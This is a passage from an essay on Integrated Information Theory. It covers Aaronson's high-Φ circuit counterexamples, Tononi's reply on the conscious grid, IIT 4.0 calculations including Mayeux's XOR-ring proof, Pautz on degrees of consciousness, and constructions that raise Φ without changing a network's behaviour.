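When units with equal rows stay together, units 3 and 4 both respond to units 1 and 2 through the row (1,2). They always receive the same number, so only one number's worth of information, log₂ 17 or about 4.09 bits, crosses the division. Separating the units with equal rows doubles this amount. The first division has the lowest value in the last column, so Φ is 8.17 bits, half of the 16.35 bits that four such units can hold.

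The same thing happens at any size. Suppose A is the smaller part and contains a fraction *c* of the units, and measure information in units of log₂ *p*. Each row occurs only twice, so A has at least |A|/2 different rows and B at least |B|/2. It follows that EI(B→A) is at least |A|/2 and EI(A→B) is at least the smaller of |A| and |B|/2. After division by |A|, the sum is at least

1/2 + min{1, 1/(2*c*) − 1/2}

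This expression reaches its lowest value, 1, only when *c* = 1/2, and an equal split attains that value only if it keeps all the equal rows together. The selected division therefore gives

Φ = (*n*/2) log₂ *p*

Aaronson suggests *n* = 10¹⁴ as a size that existing computers could manage, and argues that the circuit's Φ would then exceed any reasonable bound for a brain.

Aaronson calls the repetition an "ironic little hack" because it raises the reported Φ by making the circuit integrate less. The growth with *n* also depends on the two-step definition. Without the division by |A|, the minimum would be 2 log₂ *p* for both matrices, because splitting off one unit gives a value no higher than that. Dropping this step would not help a supporter of IIT, since the same limit would then hold for every system, and a brain modelled as ON/OFF cells could score at most 2 bits.

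### Gates with three wires

In the Vandermonde circuit, every unit takes input from every other, whereas a real logic gate has only a few wires. Φ might be much lower if one calculated it from the gates that carry out the multiplication rather than from the matrix. Aaronson answers that circuits with few wires can also mix information thoroughly.

The examples use *expander graphs*, which are sparse but have no large, nearly isolated groups. The graph shows the *n* units at one step on the left and the same units at the next step on the right, with a line from each left unit to every right unit it influences. It is an expander if, for some fixed ε above zero, every set of *k* units on the left connects to at least (1 + ε)*k* units on the right, or to all *n* if that is fewer. Three lines per unit are enough, and randomly chosen lines usually work. In the circuit, each unit on the right is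 an XOR gate that turns ON if an odd number of its three inputs were ON.

Engineers use such circuits in *low-density parity-check codes*. These codes add bits to a message so that certain groups of bits always contain an even number of ONs. A receiver detects errors by checking the groups. Each group contains only a few bits, however long the message is, so an XOR gate with a few wires can check a group.

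Aaronson proved the result for the Vandermonde circuit with repeated rows, but not for expanders or parity-check codes. Part of the missing argument is short. If A is any half of the units and B is the other half, then by the definition of an expander, at least ε*n*/2 gates in B have a wire from A. Some of these gates may have related outputs because they share inputs. But if each unit feeds only three gates, a gate shares its inputs from A with at most six others, so one can choose at least a seventh of them with no two sharing an input from A. Setting A at random then makes the outputs of the chosen gates independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same holds in the other direction, so every division into equal halves has a Φ(A,B) of at least ε*n*/7 bits, which grows in proportion to the number of gates.

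This does not yet show that Φ is large, because the definition might select a very unequal division with a small sum. Aaronson wrote that one would have to "muck around a bit" to rule such divisions out, but felt safe asserting that it could be done. In a later talk, *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* (2019), he again gave a variant of the Vandermonde circuit as the case that had been proved.

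Commenting on the 2014 post, a reader named Jonas objected that a large expander might be impossible to build because there is not enough space for all the wires. Aaronson replied that brains have the same problem, with cells near the surface and a mass of connecting fibres beneath. Any geometric limit on Φ in artificial circuits would then apply to brains as well.

### Running the circuit once or repeatedly

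Another objection is that the circuit turns an input into an output and stops, so it has no feedback. Aaronson proposes repeatedly feeding the output back in as input. The definition of effective information already assumes something similar, because it treats the input and output numbers as states of the same *n* units.

Applying the rule repeatedly does not reduce every state to zero, even when the matrix has repeated rows. In the four-unit example, (1,0,0,0) leads to (1,1,1,1), then to (4,4,15,15) and (4,4,5,5). After the first step, the two units in each pair always have the same value, and the rule permutes the 17² = 289 states of this form.

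A one-way decoder that passes data from input units to separate output units is a feedforward network, so it has zero integrated information under IIT 3.0 and 4.0. A DVD player's error correction would therefore be a counterexample only if its physical parts formed loops of the right kind.

### Virgil Griffith's letters

In June 2014, Aaronson published two letters in *Virgil Griffith opines* from Virgil Griffith, who had just finished a doctorate under Christof Koch at the California Institute of Technology after six and a half years of work on IIT. According to Aaronson's summary, Griffith agreed with him on many points. Griffith held that Φ could be at most a necessary condition for consciousness and that Tononi might have to give up the claim of sufficiency to win over scientists in other fields. He also called the unclear definition of Φ a major problem, and agreed that nobody had derived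 Φ from the axioms and that the rules for computing it contained many unjustified peculiarities.

Griffith had listed some of these faults in *A Principled Infotheoretic φ-like Measure* (2014), which shows that the older measure can exceed the entropy of the whole system. Two ON/OFF units hold at most 2 bits, but a pair made of an OR gate and a copying unit scores about 2.58 bits in one state. Duplicating a computation can also lower the score. A pair made of an AND gate and a unit that is always OFF averages 0.5 bits, and replacing the constant unit with a second AND gate reduces the average to 0.189 bits.

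The letters also included some disagreement with Aaronson. Griffith defended the idea that consciousness is widespread by comparing it with temperature, saying that Lord Kelvin's contemporaries would have found it strange that even the coldest object they had touched contained a great deal of heat. Aaronson replied that he objected to ranking an expander far above a person, not to the idea that everything is a little conscious.

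If Φ were only a necessary condition, the Vandermonde circuit would not be a counterexample, because a high score would not imply experience. But the theory would lose its central claim, that experience is identical to the structure from which the score is derived, and would have to explain what else a system needs. Griffith thought it unfair to call Φ sufficient and then add that the system must be physical. He argued that if being physical matters, Φ should have physical units rather than abstract bits.

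### The Vandermonde circuit in later versions

Tononi also pointed out that the calculation did not use IIT 3.0, the newest version at the time. Aaronson answered in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that if the axioms determined Φ, the formula should not need so many upgrades. This is a fair criticism of the derivation, but it does not show what values of Φ the newer formulas give.

The published IIT 3.0 values for XOR gates come from very small networks. *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) reports Φ for all combinations of three gates. Three XOR gates have a Φ of 1.875 or 4.125, depending on their state, and average 3.0, while three AND gates average 0.277. The XOR gates score higher because losing any one input makes an XOR gate's output unpredictable, whereas an AND gate with another input OFF stays OFF. Results for three gates cannot show how Φ grows with network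 size.

One can calculate the φs of the original Vandermonde circuit by hand under the 2023 version of IIT 4.0. Every unit receives input from every other, and severing any of these inputs makes the unit's next value equally likely to be any of *p* numbers, a loss of log₂ *p*. Each unit has *n* − 1 such inputs, so every cut loses at least log₂ *p* for every *n* − 1 connections it severs. Isolating one unit from its inputs achieves this minimum, and so does separating all the units from one another, which loses *n* log₂ *p*. When cuts tie, IIT 4.0 uses the larger loss. The matrix is invertible, so each state has exactly one predecessor and the cause side gives the same result. φs is therefore *n* log₂ *p*, or 16.35 ibits in the small example. Since *k* units can lose at most *k* log₂ *p*, no smaller group has as high a φs, and the whole circuit is a complex.

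The tie that left Φ undefined in 2014 no longer prevents a result, and the convention for settling it selects the top of Aaronson's range. The repeated rows now have the opposite of their intended effect. They discard half of the information at each step, so every state the four-unit circuit can reach has 289 possible predecessors. The chosen cause has a probability of 1/289, and φs drops to about 0.06 ibits.

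A high φs does not imply a high Φ in IIT 4.0. If a group leaves out one unit of the Vandermonde circuit, that unit's random value makes every sum random, so the group specifies nothing about the next state. Only the full set of units forms a distinction. That distinction and its relation to itself give a Φ of at most 2*n* log₂ *p*, or 32.7 ibits for the four-unit circuit, whereas the six-unit lattice of Albantakis and colleagues has a Φ of 11,452. The circuit Aaronson analysed is highly integrated in IIT 4.0 but has almost no internal structure, and it may no longer have a higher Φ than a brain.

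### How high the scores could go

In *Upper bounds for integrated information*, Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2023) calculate upper limits for the quantities in IIT 4.0. For *N* ON/OFF units, φs is at most *N*(*N* − 1), the largest number of connections that a cut can sever. Any non-empty group of units could form a distinction, so there can be up to 2ᴺ − 1 distinctions, and any non-empty set of distinctions could form a relation.

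| Units | Ceiling on φs (ibits) | Possible distinctions | Possible relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 15 | 32,767 |
| 6 | 30 | 63 | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 8 | 56 | 255 | 5.8 × 10⁷⁶ |

The upper bound on the summed value of the relations grows as *N*² times 2 to the power 2ᴺ. No system of more than one unit can reach all the individual maxima at once. If a group has the highest possible value over some units, any larger group containing it and any smaller group inside it must fall short of its own maximum over those units.

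Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also built tables of transitions whose summed values grow very fast in numerical tests, but they did not require the systems to be complexes. One of their comparison systems decodes the Hamming (7,4) code, a small parity-check code. They argue that randomly connected systems cannot have very large sums of relations, because the highest sums require groups of equal reach to have equal integrated information. Regular, grid-like networks are better candidates. If this is right, random wiring, which makes expanders easy to build, may be a disadvantage in IIT 4.0.

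### A proved case in IIT 4.0

Aaronson's broad claim that very simple circuits can have arbitrarily large Φ holds in the 2023 version of IIT 4.0. Mayeux (2026) proves it for rings of XOR gates in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*. It is still only presumed for expander graphs. Mayeux writes that examples of highly expansive networks had circulated informally, but that nobody had proved a growing lower bound on Φ for any family of networks. AI assistants helped produce the proof, and the proof assistant Lean checked both main theorems.

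Each unit in Mayeux's ring is an XOR gate that reads itself and its next two neighbours clockwise. The number of units, *N*, must be at least 8 and not a multiple of 3. In every state, the whole ring has a φs of at least 4 ibits and every smaller group has less than 4, so the ring is a complex. With all units ON,

Φ ≥ 2^⌊*N*²/8⌋ × 2⁻ᴺ / (2*N*) − 1

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The bound says nothing useful for very small rings, but it exceeds 26 million for 20 units and 10⁴⁶ for 40.

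Φ is large because every stretch of three or more neighbouring units forms a distinction. A stretch of five, for example, contains all the inputs of three gates and so determines their next states. The number of stretches that include a given unit grows with the square of *N*, and their distinctions all overlap on that unit, so each additional one roughly doubles the number of relations. The whole ring's φs does not grow with its size, and Mayeux's comparison of cuts implies that it stays below 8 ibits.

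A ring is very far from an expander, since even a long stretch of it sends wires to only two units outside. A network therefore doesn't need to be an expander to have a huge Φ in IIT 4.0. A sparse expander of XOR gates might have an even higher Φ, because it could have exponentially many overlapping groups that form distinctions. Mayeux originally expected the ring to have that many, but it has too few, and no published proof shows that an expander does.

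The presumption nevertheless appears in recent work as a settled result. Barrett and colleagues write that the Φ of "expander grids" grows without bound as the number of gates increases, but they give no derivation. They apply the name to square grids, which are not expanders in the mathematical sense because a straight cut through the middle of a large grid severs only a small fraction of its links.

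### What noise changes

Mayeux's gates never make errors. Under the revision by Mayner and colleagues, which Tanabe also uses, a fully deterministic system has a φs of zero, so neither the ring nor the Vandermonde circuit is a complex. A little noise makes the ring a complex again. Suppose each gate gives the right result with probability η, very close to 1. Under the revised formula, φs is then at most −*N* log₂ η for the whole ring and at most −*k* log₂ η for a group of *k* units. When errors are rare enough, the whole ring reaches its limit, so its φs is higher than that of any smaller group. A ring of 20 gates that each fail once in a thousand steps is a complex, though its φs is only about 0.03 ibits. Its Φ is probably still enormous, since rare errors barely alter what each stretch specifies, but no published proof covers this case.

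The same reasoning applies to an expander of XOR gates if every gate can influence every other through the links and each state has exactly one predecessor when there are no errors. All physical circuits have some noise, so the revision doesn't remove the objection for them.

Noise also exposes the weakness that Aaronson noticed in the two-step definition. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines four noisy parity units under the revised formula, for which the highest possible φs is 1.21. When all four units are correct about 82 per cent of the time, φs is 1.13. If one unit becomes slightly less reliable, φs drops to 0.33, because the formula selects a cut that severs fewer connections and then reports its smaller, undivided loss. The paper reports 849 such jumps in 400 random networks, and nearly all of them changed φs by at least a quarter.

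Φ is much steadier than φs in the four-unit example. He and colleagues found that, across the same small change in reliability, the full cause-effect structure changed by 0.02 per cent and the selected system stayed the same. The erratic values of φs are a defect in the measure, but they are no reason to expect the very large Φ of a simple XOR network to disappear in a real circuit.

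## The square grid and the line

Tononi answered Aaronson in 2014 with a 14-page essay, *Why Scott should stare at a blank wall and reconsider (or, the conscious grid)*. He did not dispute that the expander circuit would score high, and he accepted that a large expander of XOR gates is conscious. He added that the expander wiring is not necessary, since XOR gates in a flat square grid would be conscious too. Aaronson published the essay with his own reply, and Koch and the philosopher David Chalmers joined the argument in the comments.

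### Why a grid scores higher than a line

Aaronson puts the Φ of a square grid of *n* gates at about √*n*. For gates in a straight line, Φ stays at a small constant however long the line is. If each gate reads its immediate neighbours, the difference comes from how many bits cross the cut in each direction when each network is cut in half. The measure Aaronson used for his first circuits counts bits in the same way.

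In the line, only one gate on each side of the cut receives input from the other side. Setting one half at random therefore makes one gate in the other half unpredictable. One bit crosses in each direction, so the total is 2 bits whether the line has ten gates or a million.

A million gates in a square form 1,000 rows. A straight cut down the middle separates 1,000 pairs of neighbours, so 1,000 bits cross in each direction, for a total of 2,000 bits, or 2√*n*. Fewer bits cross if the cut removes only a small corner, but the measure corrects for the size of the smaller part, and a small corner has a long edge relative to its area. Any cut that divides an expander in half separates a number of connected pairs proportional to *n*, so its Φ grows in proportion to *n*.

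The grid is a less practical counterexample than an expander because its Φ grows only with the square root of the number of gates. A grid would need about 2.5 × 10²⁷ gates to reach 10¹⁴ bits, and at ten nanometres per gate it would be 500 kilometres wide. Still, its Φ has no upper limit, and nobody knows whether a brain's Φ is anywhere near 10¹⁴ bits.

Aaronson first wrote that the line would not be conscious by IIT's standards. Koch objected that the line's Φ is above zero, and that even a photodiode connected to one bit of memory has a minimal experience. Aaronson replied that his argument holds as long as Φ is tiny, even if it isn't zero. Koch then agreed about the scaling and accepted its implication that flat creatures like those in Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland* would have only a tiny consciousness.

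### Six units in IIT 4.0

These growth rates apply to the older measure. In IIT 4.0, φs and Φ need not grow together. Albantakis and colleagues analysed a noisy six-unit ring with one unit ON and five OFF, and found a φs of 1.74 ibits and a Φ of 7.65.

Φ is the sum of the contributions from distinctions and relations. Each unit copies correctly with a probability of about 0.982, so its distinction contributes 0.982 × log₂(2 × 0.982), or 0.956 ibits. As in the copying pair, larger groups add no distinctions. Each unit is the effect in its predecessor's distinction and the cause in its successor's. If these two distinctions specify the same state for the unit, they form a relation that contributes half as much, 0.478 ibits. In the state that Albantakis and colleagues chose, this happens at four of the six units, so Φ is 6 × 0.956 + 4 × 0.478 = 7.65 ibits.

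A longer ring has more Φ, since each new unit adds a distinction and at most one relation. Adding units leaves φs exactly the same only when copying is perfect, although Albantakis and colleagues write that φs would not change. With noise, the formula for φs multiplies the loss from the weakest cut by the probability that every unit copies correctly, and this probability falls as the ring grows. At their noise level, φs would be about 1.57 for 12 units and 0.32 for 100. With all its units ON, the ring of 100 would have a Φ of about 143.

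Albantakis and colleagues compare the ring with a lattice that also has six units, the same noise level and the same state. The lattice's units share some of their inputs and outputs, so many groups of units have joint causes and effects of their own. As a result, the lattice has 27 of the 63 possible distinctions and a Φ of 11,452 ibits, about 1,500 times the ring's. The whole difference comes from the pattern of connections.

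The lattice differs from Tononi's grid in more than size. Its threshold units are more likely to turn ON the larger the weighted sum of their inputs, and the weights differ from unit to unit, whereas every gate in the grid follows the same XOR rule. Albantakis and colleagues claim that large lattices of specialised units with different functions have extraordinarily rich structures, but they cite only preliminary work for this. Six units are also too few to show how a lattice's properties change with size. A lattice that is a single complex at six units may not be one when it is larger, since slightly different wiring is enough to give a group of four a higher score than the whole.

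Mayeux's ring of XOR gates is better evidence about growth, and it undermines the contrast between the line and the grid. The ring is one-dimensional, and its φs stays small at any size, as Aaronson's reasoning about the line would suggest, but its Φ grows enormously. Under IIT 4.0, then, a row of gates joined at the ends can have an enormous amount of experience without a second dimension. This removes the odd jump from line to plane that Aaronson ridiculed, but it exposes the theory to the same objection with a smaller and simpler object.

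For a large physical grid, noise may matter more than dimension. Suppose each gate fails once in a thousand steps, and the weakest cut through any square patch runs straight down the middle. If each state of a patch of *k* gates has only one predecessor when no gate fails, the patch's φs under the 2023 formula is roughly 2√*k* × 0.999ᵏ. This peaks at about 27 ibits, for patches of around 500 gates. For a grid of a million gates it is practically zero, because the gates would almost never all work correctly at once. Under the capped formula of 2025, the patch size with the highest φs rises to about 3,000 gates, still a very small part of the grid. A large noisy grid would therefore probably not be one conscious system, whatever its Φ would be if it were. Tononi's verdict would hold only if the gates were very reliable or the grid were much smaller.

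### Whether intuition is a test

Tononi's first argument for accepting the conscious grid is that a theory has to fit the facts, and that common sense is a poor guide to them. Aaronson compares this to pointing out that people once found it obvious that the Sun went round the Earth. He objects that the comparison works only if researchers agree on what "consciousness" means, and they don't yet. In his view, clear cases give the word its meaning.

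Aaronson's first example is from mathematics. Suppose someone proposed a new definition of "continuous function" under which a step function was continuous and *x*² was not. Mathematicians would reject the definition rather than conclude that *x*² is discontinuous, because they wanted a definition that separates curves like *x*² from jumps like the step. Similarly, a thermometer that shows boiling water to be colder than ice is broken. Physicists could define heat by the motion of molecules because this gave the right answer for ice and boiling water, and they could then apply the definition where touch is no guide. Aaronson wants a theory of consciousness to work the same way. It should classify awake people as conscious, and rocks, walls and error-correcting codes as not conscious, before anyone uses it to judge fish, fetuses, coma patients and AI.

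*Virgil Griffith opines* compares IIT's selective ranking to a theory of temperature on which an ice cube is hotter than the Sun but a popsicle is colder. Tononi and Koch regard the selectivity as an advantage. According to *Consciousness*, some very simple systems may have a little experience, but a heap of sand or a group of people has none as a whole.

Chalmers defended IIT on the question of meaning. A word like "chair" gets its meaning from the things people call chairs, so people could hardly be wrong about most of them. "Consciousness", he suggested, gets its meaning from each person's acquaintance with their own experience. A solipsist who believes nobody else is conscious is mistaken about other people but uses the word in the ordinary sense. The same would be true of someone who believes grids are conscious.

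Another commenter, Adam McKenty, adapted the heat example. He imagined people who could feel heat only in an electric kettle. They might decide that a frying pan cannot be hot because it has no cord or switch. Their guesses would be good for things like kettles but worthless for a general theory of heat.

McKenty's version is closer to the real situation than Aaronson's, because anyone can touch both ice and boiling water, but nobody can compare being a person with being a grid. The claim that walls are unconscious is a belief about walls and doesn't follow from the meaning of "consciousness". Aaronson partly conceded this when he distinguished consciousness from "apparent consciousness", the intelligent behaviour that leads reasonable people to infer consciousness, and let the clear cases define apparent consciousness. But Tononi never said that a grid behaves intelligently, and if the clear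 cases settle only apparent consciousness, they cannot refute a theory of consciousness itself.

Doubts that the grid is conscious can still count as evidence against IIT. Astronomers had observations that contradicted common sense about the Sun, but nobody has an observation that favours the conscious grid. Chalmers held that we should accept strange verdicts about other systems if they come from the simplest theory that predicts all the clear data about human experience. He did not think IIT had met that standard, since nobody could calculate what it predicts for a whole brain. Until someone can, doubts about the grid are reasonable, although they don't prove that IIT describes something other than consciousness.

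Chalmers also questioned whether the axioms are sufficient. They may describe properties that every experience has but not everything that makes something an experience. He proposed adding the axiom that an experience is always available to a subject who can use it. A grid of gates does nothing comparable to a visual system, which uses its information to guide a person.

Albantakis and colleagues, who support IIT, answer this kind of proposal by arguing that their list of what all experiences share is complete. Their reason is that one can conceive of an experience without any of the other candidates, such as a sense of self or a distinction between subject and object. Even if they are right, some physical systems without experience, perhaps including the grid, may still fit the list once it is translated into causes and effects.

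### The cerebellum

Tononi proposes to judge theories by facts about the brain, and the cerebellum is his main example. In the passages Aaronson quotes, Tononi says the cerebellum has about 69 billion nerve cells, compared with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. Yet people who lose their cerebellum remain conscious, while losing the cortex ends consciousness. Tononi attributes the difference to wiring, because the modules of the cerebellum have no lateral connections with one another. Albantakis and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network of six units in three strongly linked pairs. The links between pairs are weak, so the network splits into three complexes, each with at most three distinctions and five relations.

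Aaronson asks how Tononi knows that the cerebellum is unconscious. It might have an experience of its own, as rich as the cortex's, which surgery would destroy without the patient noticing. Most people find that absurd, but Tononi has told them not to trust that kind of reaction to the grid. Aaronson concludes that if the cerebellum counts in favour of IIT, the grid must count against it.

Koch replied that IIT does not imply that the cerebellum would be unconscious by itself, and that its Φ is probably above zero. He said the theory explains why patients who lose their cerebellum do not report losing consciousness, even though their walking and speech may suffer. Aaronson had noticed that Tononi spoke only of "our" consciousness, but thought the restriction made no difference. He thought a low Φ in the cerebellum can support IIT only if the cerebellum has no consciousness at all.

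Aaronson's argument is weakest here. IIT makes claims about the borders of conscious systems as well as about their scores. If the cerebellum belonged to the complex that has the patient's experience, removing it should change that experience, and the patient could say so. The patient's report can therefore test the claim without any opinion about what cerebellar tissue might feel on its own. A grid cannot report anything, so Tononi can consistently use the cerebellum as evidence and dismiss intuitions about the grid. Dreamless sleep, another of his examples, is weaker evidence because sleepers can report only after they wake, and they may have forgotten an experience.

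Even so, the cerebellum gives IIT only modest support. The argument relies on the general pattern of its wiring, since nobody has calculated its φs. A rival theory could explain the same reports by the cerebellum's function. More importantly, the finding is about which parts of a conscious person's brain contribute to their experience, so it cannot show that integration is enough for experience in an object without a brain.

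Aaronson made a related comparison with skin, whose cells might form a sheet in which each interacts with its neighbours. Nobody thinks that skin contributes much to consciousness, and he complained that neuroscience textbooks don't mention this only because it is too obvious. A supporter of IIT can say that the skin, like the cerebellum, lies outside the person's complex. But if skin cells interacted as the gates in a grid do, IIT would imply that the skin has its own experience, and no report from the person could confirm or refute that.

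### What a blank wall looks like

In his positive argument, Tononi asks readers to stare at a blank wall. In his view, a person having this seemingly empty experience is aware of many places at once, some to the left of others, some above, some close together and some far apart, without having to work any of this out. According to IIT, something in the physical system must correspond to each of these features. Tononi argues that units in a grid have the right causal relationships, whether they are ON or OFF, and that the grid creates space from its own perspective instead of representing it for an observer.

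Aaronson first read Tononi as arguing from what it is like to see a wall to what it is like to be a wall. He replied that although a person can smell a rose, the rose cannot smell the person. He later apologised for suggesting that Tononi meant something so silly. Chalmers offered a better reading, in which conscious experience has a certain structure, the grid has that structure too, and anything with that structure is conscious. The last step is the doubtful one, and the experience of looking at a wall does not support it.

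Andrew Haun and Tononi gave a fuller account in 2019. They describe experienced space as a collection of spots of all sizes, which overlap, contain one another and join into larger spots. They show that the causes and effects in a simulated grid are related in similar ways. If their account is correct, changing the connections in the right part of a person's brain should warp the space that person experiences, even if the activity there stays the same.

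Albantakis and colleagues give a small example of how overlap can produce order. Suppose a system of three units, *a*, *b* and *c*, has one effect on each unit and one on all three together. These four effects form only three relations, which don't place *b* between *a* and *c*. Adding an effect on the pair *a* and *b* and another on the pair *b* and *c*, but none on the pair *a* and *c*, raises the number of relations to 17. The overlaps then put the units in the order *a*, *b*, *c*.

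Grasso, Haun and Tononi's *Of maps and grids* applies the account to two functionally equivalent networks. Both represent the position of a target and direct the gaze to it. One is a grid with lateral connections, like an area of cortex, and the other is a "map" without them, modelled on a circuit in the midbrain. According to IIT, only the grid can account for the feeling that space is extended. The comparison shows what IIT adds to a description of function, but it can't confirm that the addition is correct, because both networks perform the same task.

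One of Aaronson's commenters questioned whether the experience of a wall contains the relations between all the places on it. A person may instead work out each relation when they attend to it. The commenter cited experiments in which people see a picture for a fraction of a second and gain information about it gradually. If the commenter is right, the grid may have far more structure than the experience it is supposed to explain. A supporter of the theory can reply that people experience more in a brief moment than they can report, but then introspection is less reliable evidence for the structure than Tononi needs.

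Aaronson himself objects that a rope looks structured too, since its points lie in a definite order, with some between others. If structure in what people see were a reason to think a grid of gates has experience, it would be an equally good reason to think a row of gates does. Koch answered that mammalian brains are full of flat sheets. The area of the cortex varies about 50,000-fold from the tree shrew to the blue whale, while its thickness varies only two- to fourfold.

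Koch's answer helps with part of the objection. People see a rope with the same sheet of cortex they use to see a wall, so the way a rope looks is no evidence about rows of gates. But the way a wall looks is also no evidence about isolated grids, because whenever someone can report an experience of space, the sheet is part of a working brain. The argument makes it plausible that such sheets give human experience its spatial character. It does not show that a sheet alone has any experience, so Aaronson is right to reject it as support for the claim that the grid is conscious.

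His further complaint, that IIT arbitrarily attributes consciousness to the grid but not to the row, no longer applies to IIT 4.0. The example with *a*, *b* and *c* is a row, and Mayeux's ring shows that a one-dimensional network can have a large Φ. A supporter of IIT can now say that a suitably wired row would experience something like a one-dimensional space.

### Ten times as conscious

In a 2019 talk, Aaronson asked whether a large XOR grid is to humans as humans are to bacteria. The philosopher Adam Pautz thinks strange implications like this are not decisive against IIT, because good physical theories have strange implications too. He asks instead what the implication means. In a comment that the journalist John Horgan published in *Consciousness and "Crazyism"*, Pautz imagines a grid with ten times the Φ of a person's brain. IIT implies that the grid has ten times as much consciousness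 as the person, even when the person is fully awake. Pautz does not see what there would be ten times as much of.

Pautz (2019), in *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, considers five ways in which experiences or creatures can differ in degree:

- **Intensity.** A rock concert is a more intense experience than a faint noise. But Tononi says that a person looking at a blank wall can be highly conscious, and that experience isn't intense.
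- **Complexity.** A Paris street is a more complex sight than a blank wall, so Pautz rejects this for the same reason.
- **Determinacy.** Things at the edge of vision look less definite than things in the centre. This has an upper limit, because a shade of colour can be no more specific than fully specific, while Φ has no limit.
- **Access.** An alert person takes in more of an experience than a sleepy one. Nobody can take in more than all of it, and a grid has no cognitive system to take in anything.
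- **Repertoire.** People can have a greater variety of experiences than snails. This has no upper limit, and some of Tononi's remarks from 2008 suggest it. But someone who lost their sense of smell while looking at a white screen would then become less conscious, although what they were experiencing had not changed.

Tononi and Koch also say that a drowsy person is less conscious than an alert one, though drowsiness doesn't obviously reduce the range of experiences a person could have. Pautz concludes that the theory is not yet clear enough to call true or false.

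In reply to Pautz's comment, Garrett Mindt, who describes himself as something of an IIT sympathiser, wrote that consciousness may come in degrees that people can't imagine because they experience only their own. Pautz considers a similar idea in the 2019 paper and finds that it conflicts with what Tononi and Koch say. If a person's level of consciousness rises and falls with age, alertness and alcohol, people must know at least part of the scale from experience.

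Pautz dismisses complexity too quickly. He takes the experience of a blank wall to be simple, but Tononi argues that it isn't. The later IIT 4.0 fits this reading well. A system with ten times the Φ has ten times as much structure, counted in distinctions and relations. This gives Pautz a definite quantity with no upper limit.

The formula for Φ does not specify how anyone would recognise a given amount of Φ in experience. In one five-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues analyse, disabling a single unit lowers Φ from 22.26 to 3.35, about 15 per cent of its original value. No known test could show that a person's consciousness had fallen by the same proportion. Comparisons between waking, drowsiness and deep sleep can at best rank those states, and many different formulas would produce the same ranking. The claim that a grid is ten times as conscious as a person requires a scale on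 which ratios are meaningful, and so far only the formula provides one.

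## Any behaviour with any score

Unrolling a network reduces its score to zero and keeps its behaviour for a limited time. In the appendices to their 2019 paper, Doerig and colleagues also describe a way to raise the score. They put a simple high-scoring circuit, such as an expander or a grid of XOR gates, inside a feedforward network and cancel the circuit's effect on the signal. If this works, a network with any behaviour can have an arbitrarily high Φ. Kleiner and Hoel later turned the idea behind pairs of networks that behave alike but score differently into a general theorem, which also threatens IIT's rivals.

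### Inserting a circuit and cancelling its effect

Suppose a feedforward network turns an input *x* into an output F(*x*). One can split it at any layer into an earlier part, f₁, and a later part, f₂, so that F(*x*) = f₂(f₁(*x*)). The inserted device receives the signal from the earlier part and transforms it by some function *g*. A further feedforward network applies the inverse, *g*⁻¹, and hands the restored signal to the later part:

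f₂( *g*⁻¹( *g*( f₁(*x*) ) ) ) = f₂( f₁(*x*) ) = F(*x*)

*g* has an inverse if it never turns two different signals into the same one, and a large enough feedforward network can then approximate that inverse as closely as one likes. All the loops are inside the device. Doerig and colleagues argue that the feedforward parts add nothing to Φ, so the modified network has exactly the same Φ as the device, and no experiment on its behaviour could reveal the change.

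Their example of a device is a circuit that repeatedly multiplies its state by an invertible Vandermonde matrix. But every division of this circuit ties, so the 2014 measure gives it no definite value. The version with repeated rows has a definite value, but it can't be inverted because it discards half of the information.

The appendix also mixes two versions of the theory. The guarantee that feedforward parts score zero comes from IIT 3.0. The measure Aaronson used adds up the influence in both directions across a division, so it gives a feedforward network a positive score too.

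A builder can work around the missing inverse by sending fewer signals. Suppose the earlier layers put two numbers, *a* and *b*, in the first two units and set the other two to 0. The device with repeated rows then returns *a* + *b* in one pair of units and *a* + 2*b* in the other, and subtraction recovers both numbers. The score stays the same because the measure sets the units to random values, whether or not the network ever uses those values.

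Memory is a harder problem. Doerig and colleagues write the device's effect as a function of its present input, but units that influence one another also carry traces of earlier inputs. If each new signal overwrote the units, their previous states would have no effect, and the device would have no integration at that step. The signal therefore has to combine with the previous states, and the cancelling network has to remove those states as well.

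A feedforward network needs very little memory to recover the signal a device receives. Suppose the device's next state is its present state multiplied by a matrix *M*, plus the new signal. The network can keep a copy of the present state for one step, multiply the copy by *M*, and subtract the result from the device's next state, which leaves the signal. This works even if *M* has no inverse, and however long the device has been running.

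### A small example

The two units that copy each other can serve as the device. B copies A as before, and A turns ON if either the new input or B's previous state is ON, but not both. Unit D stores B's previous state. The output unit, C, applies XOR to the previous states of A and D. All four start OFF.

| Step | Input | A | B | D | C (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
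| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

C repeats the input one step late. Two copying units in a row would do the same, but they contain no complex. A and B form a complex, and under the 2023 version of IIT 4.0 its φs is 2 ibits at every step, because the input only determines whether A copies B or takes the opposite state.

The behaviour still matches when A and B are noisy. If each errs one time in ten, their φs under the 2025 formula is about 0.30. An error in A makes one output wrong, but an error in B makes none wrong because it reaches C through both A and D, and the two effects cancel. If C and D are reliable, the output has exactly the same pattern of errors as a row of two copying units in which the first errs one time in ten.

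One can raise Φ as well by replacing the pair with Mayeux's ring of XOR gates and feeding the signal into one gate. That gate reads three units of the ring, so three storage units and one XOR gate recover the signal, however large the ring is. With 40 gates, all ON, and no incoming signal, Mayeux's lower bound puts Φ above 10⁴⁶ ibits. The whole apparatus passes on one bit per step. The claim in the appendix therefore holds for the 2023 version of IIT 4.0, although the appendix's example does not establish it.

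### A reservoir that does the work

The inserted circuit contributes nothing to the task, but Doerig and colleagues also propose a design in which the recurrent part is useful. In *reservoir computing*, a fixed recurrent network, called the reservoir, receives the input, and training adjusts only a feedforward readout that converts the reservoir's state into an output. Such a system can approximate any input-output function if the reservoir is large enough and its dynamics are rich enough. If a high-scoring circuit served as the reservoir, it could perform any task, depending on the readout, while its Φ stayed the same.

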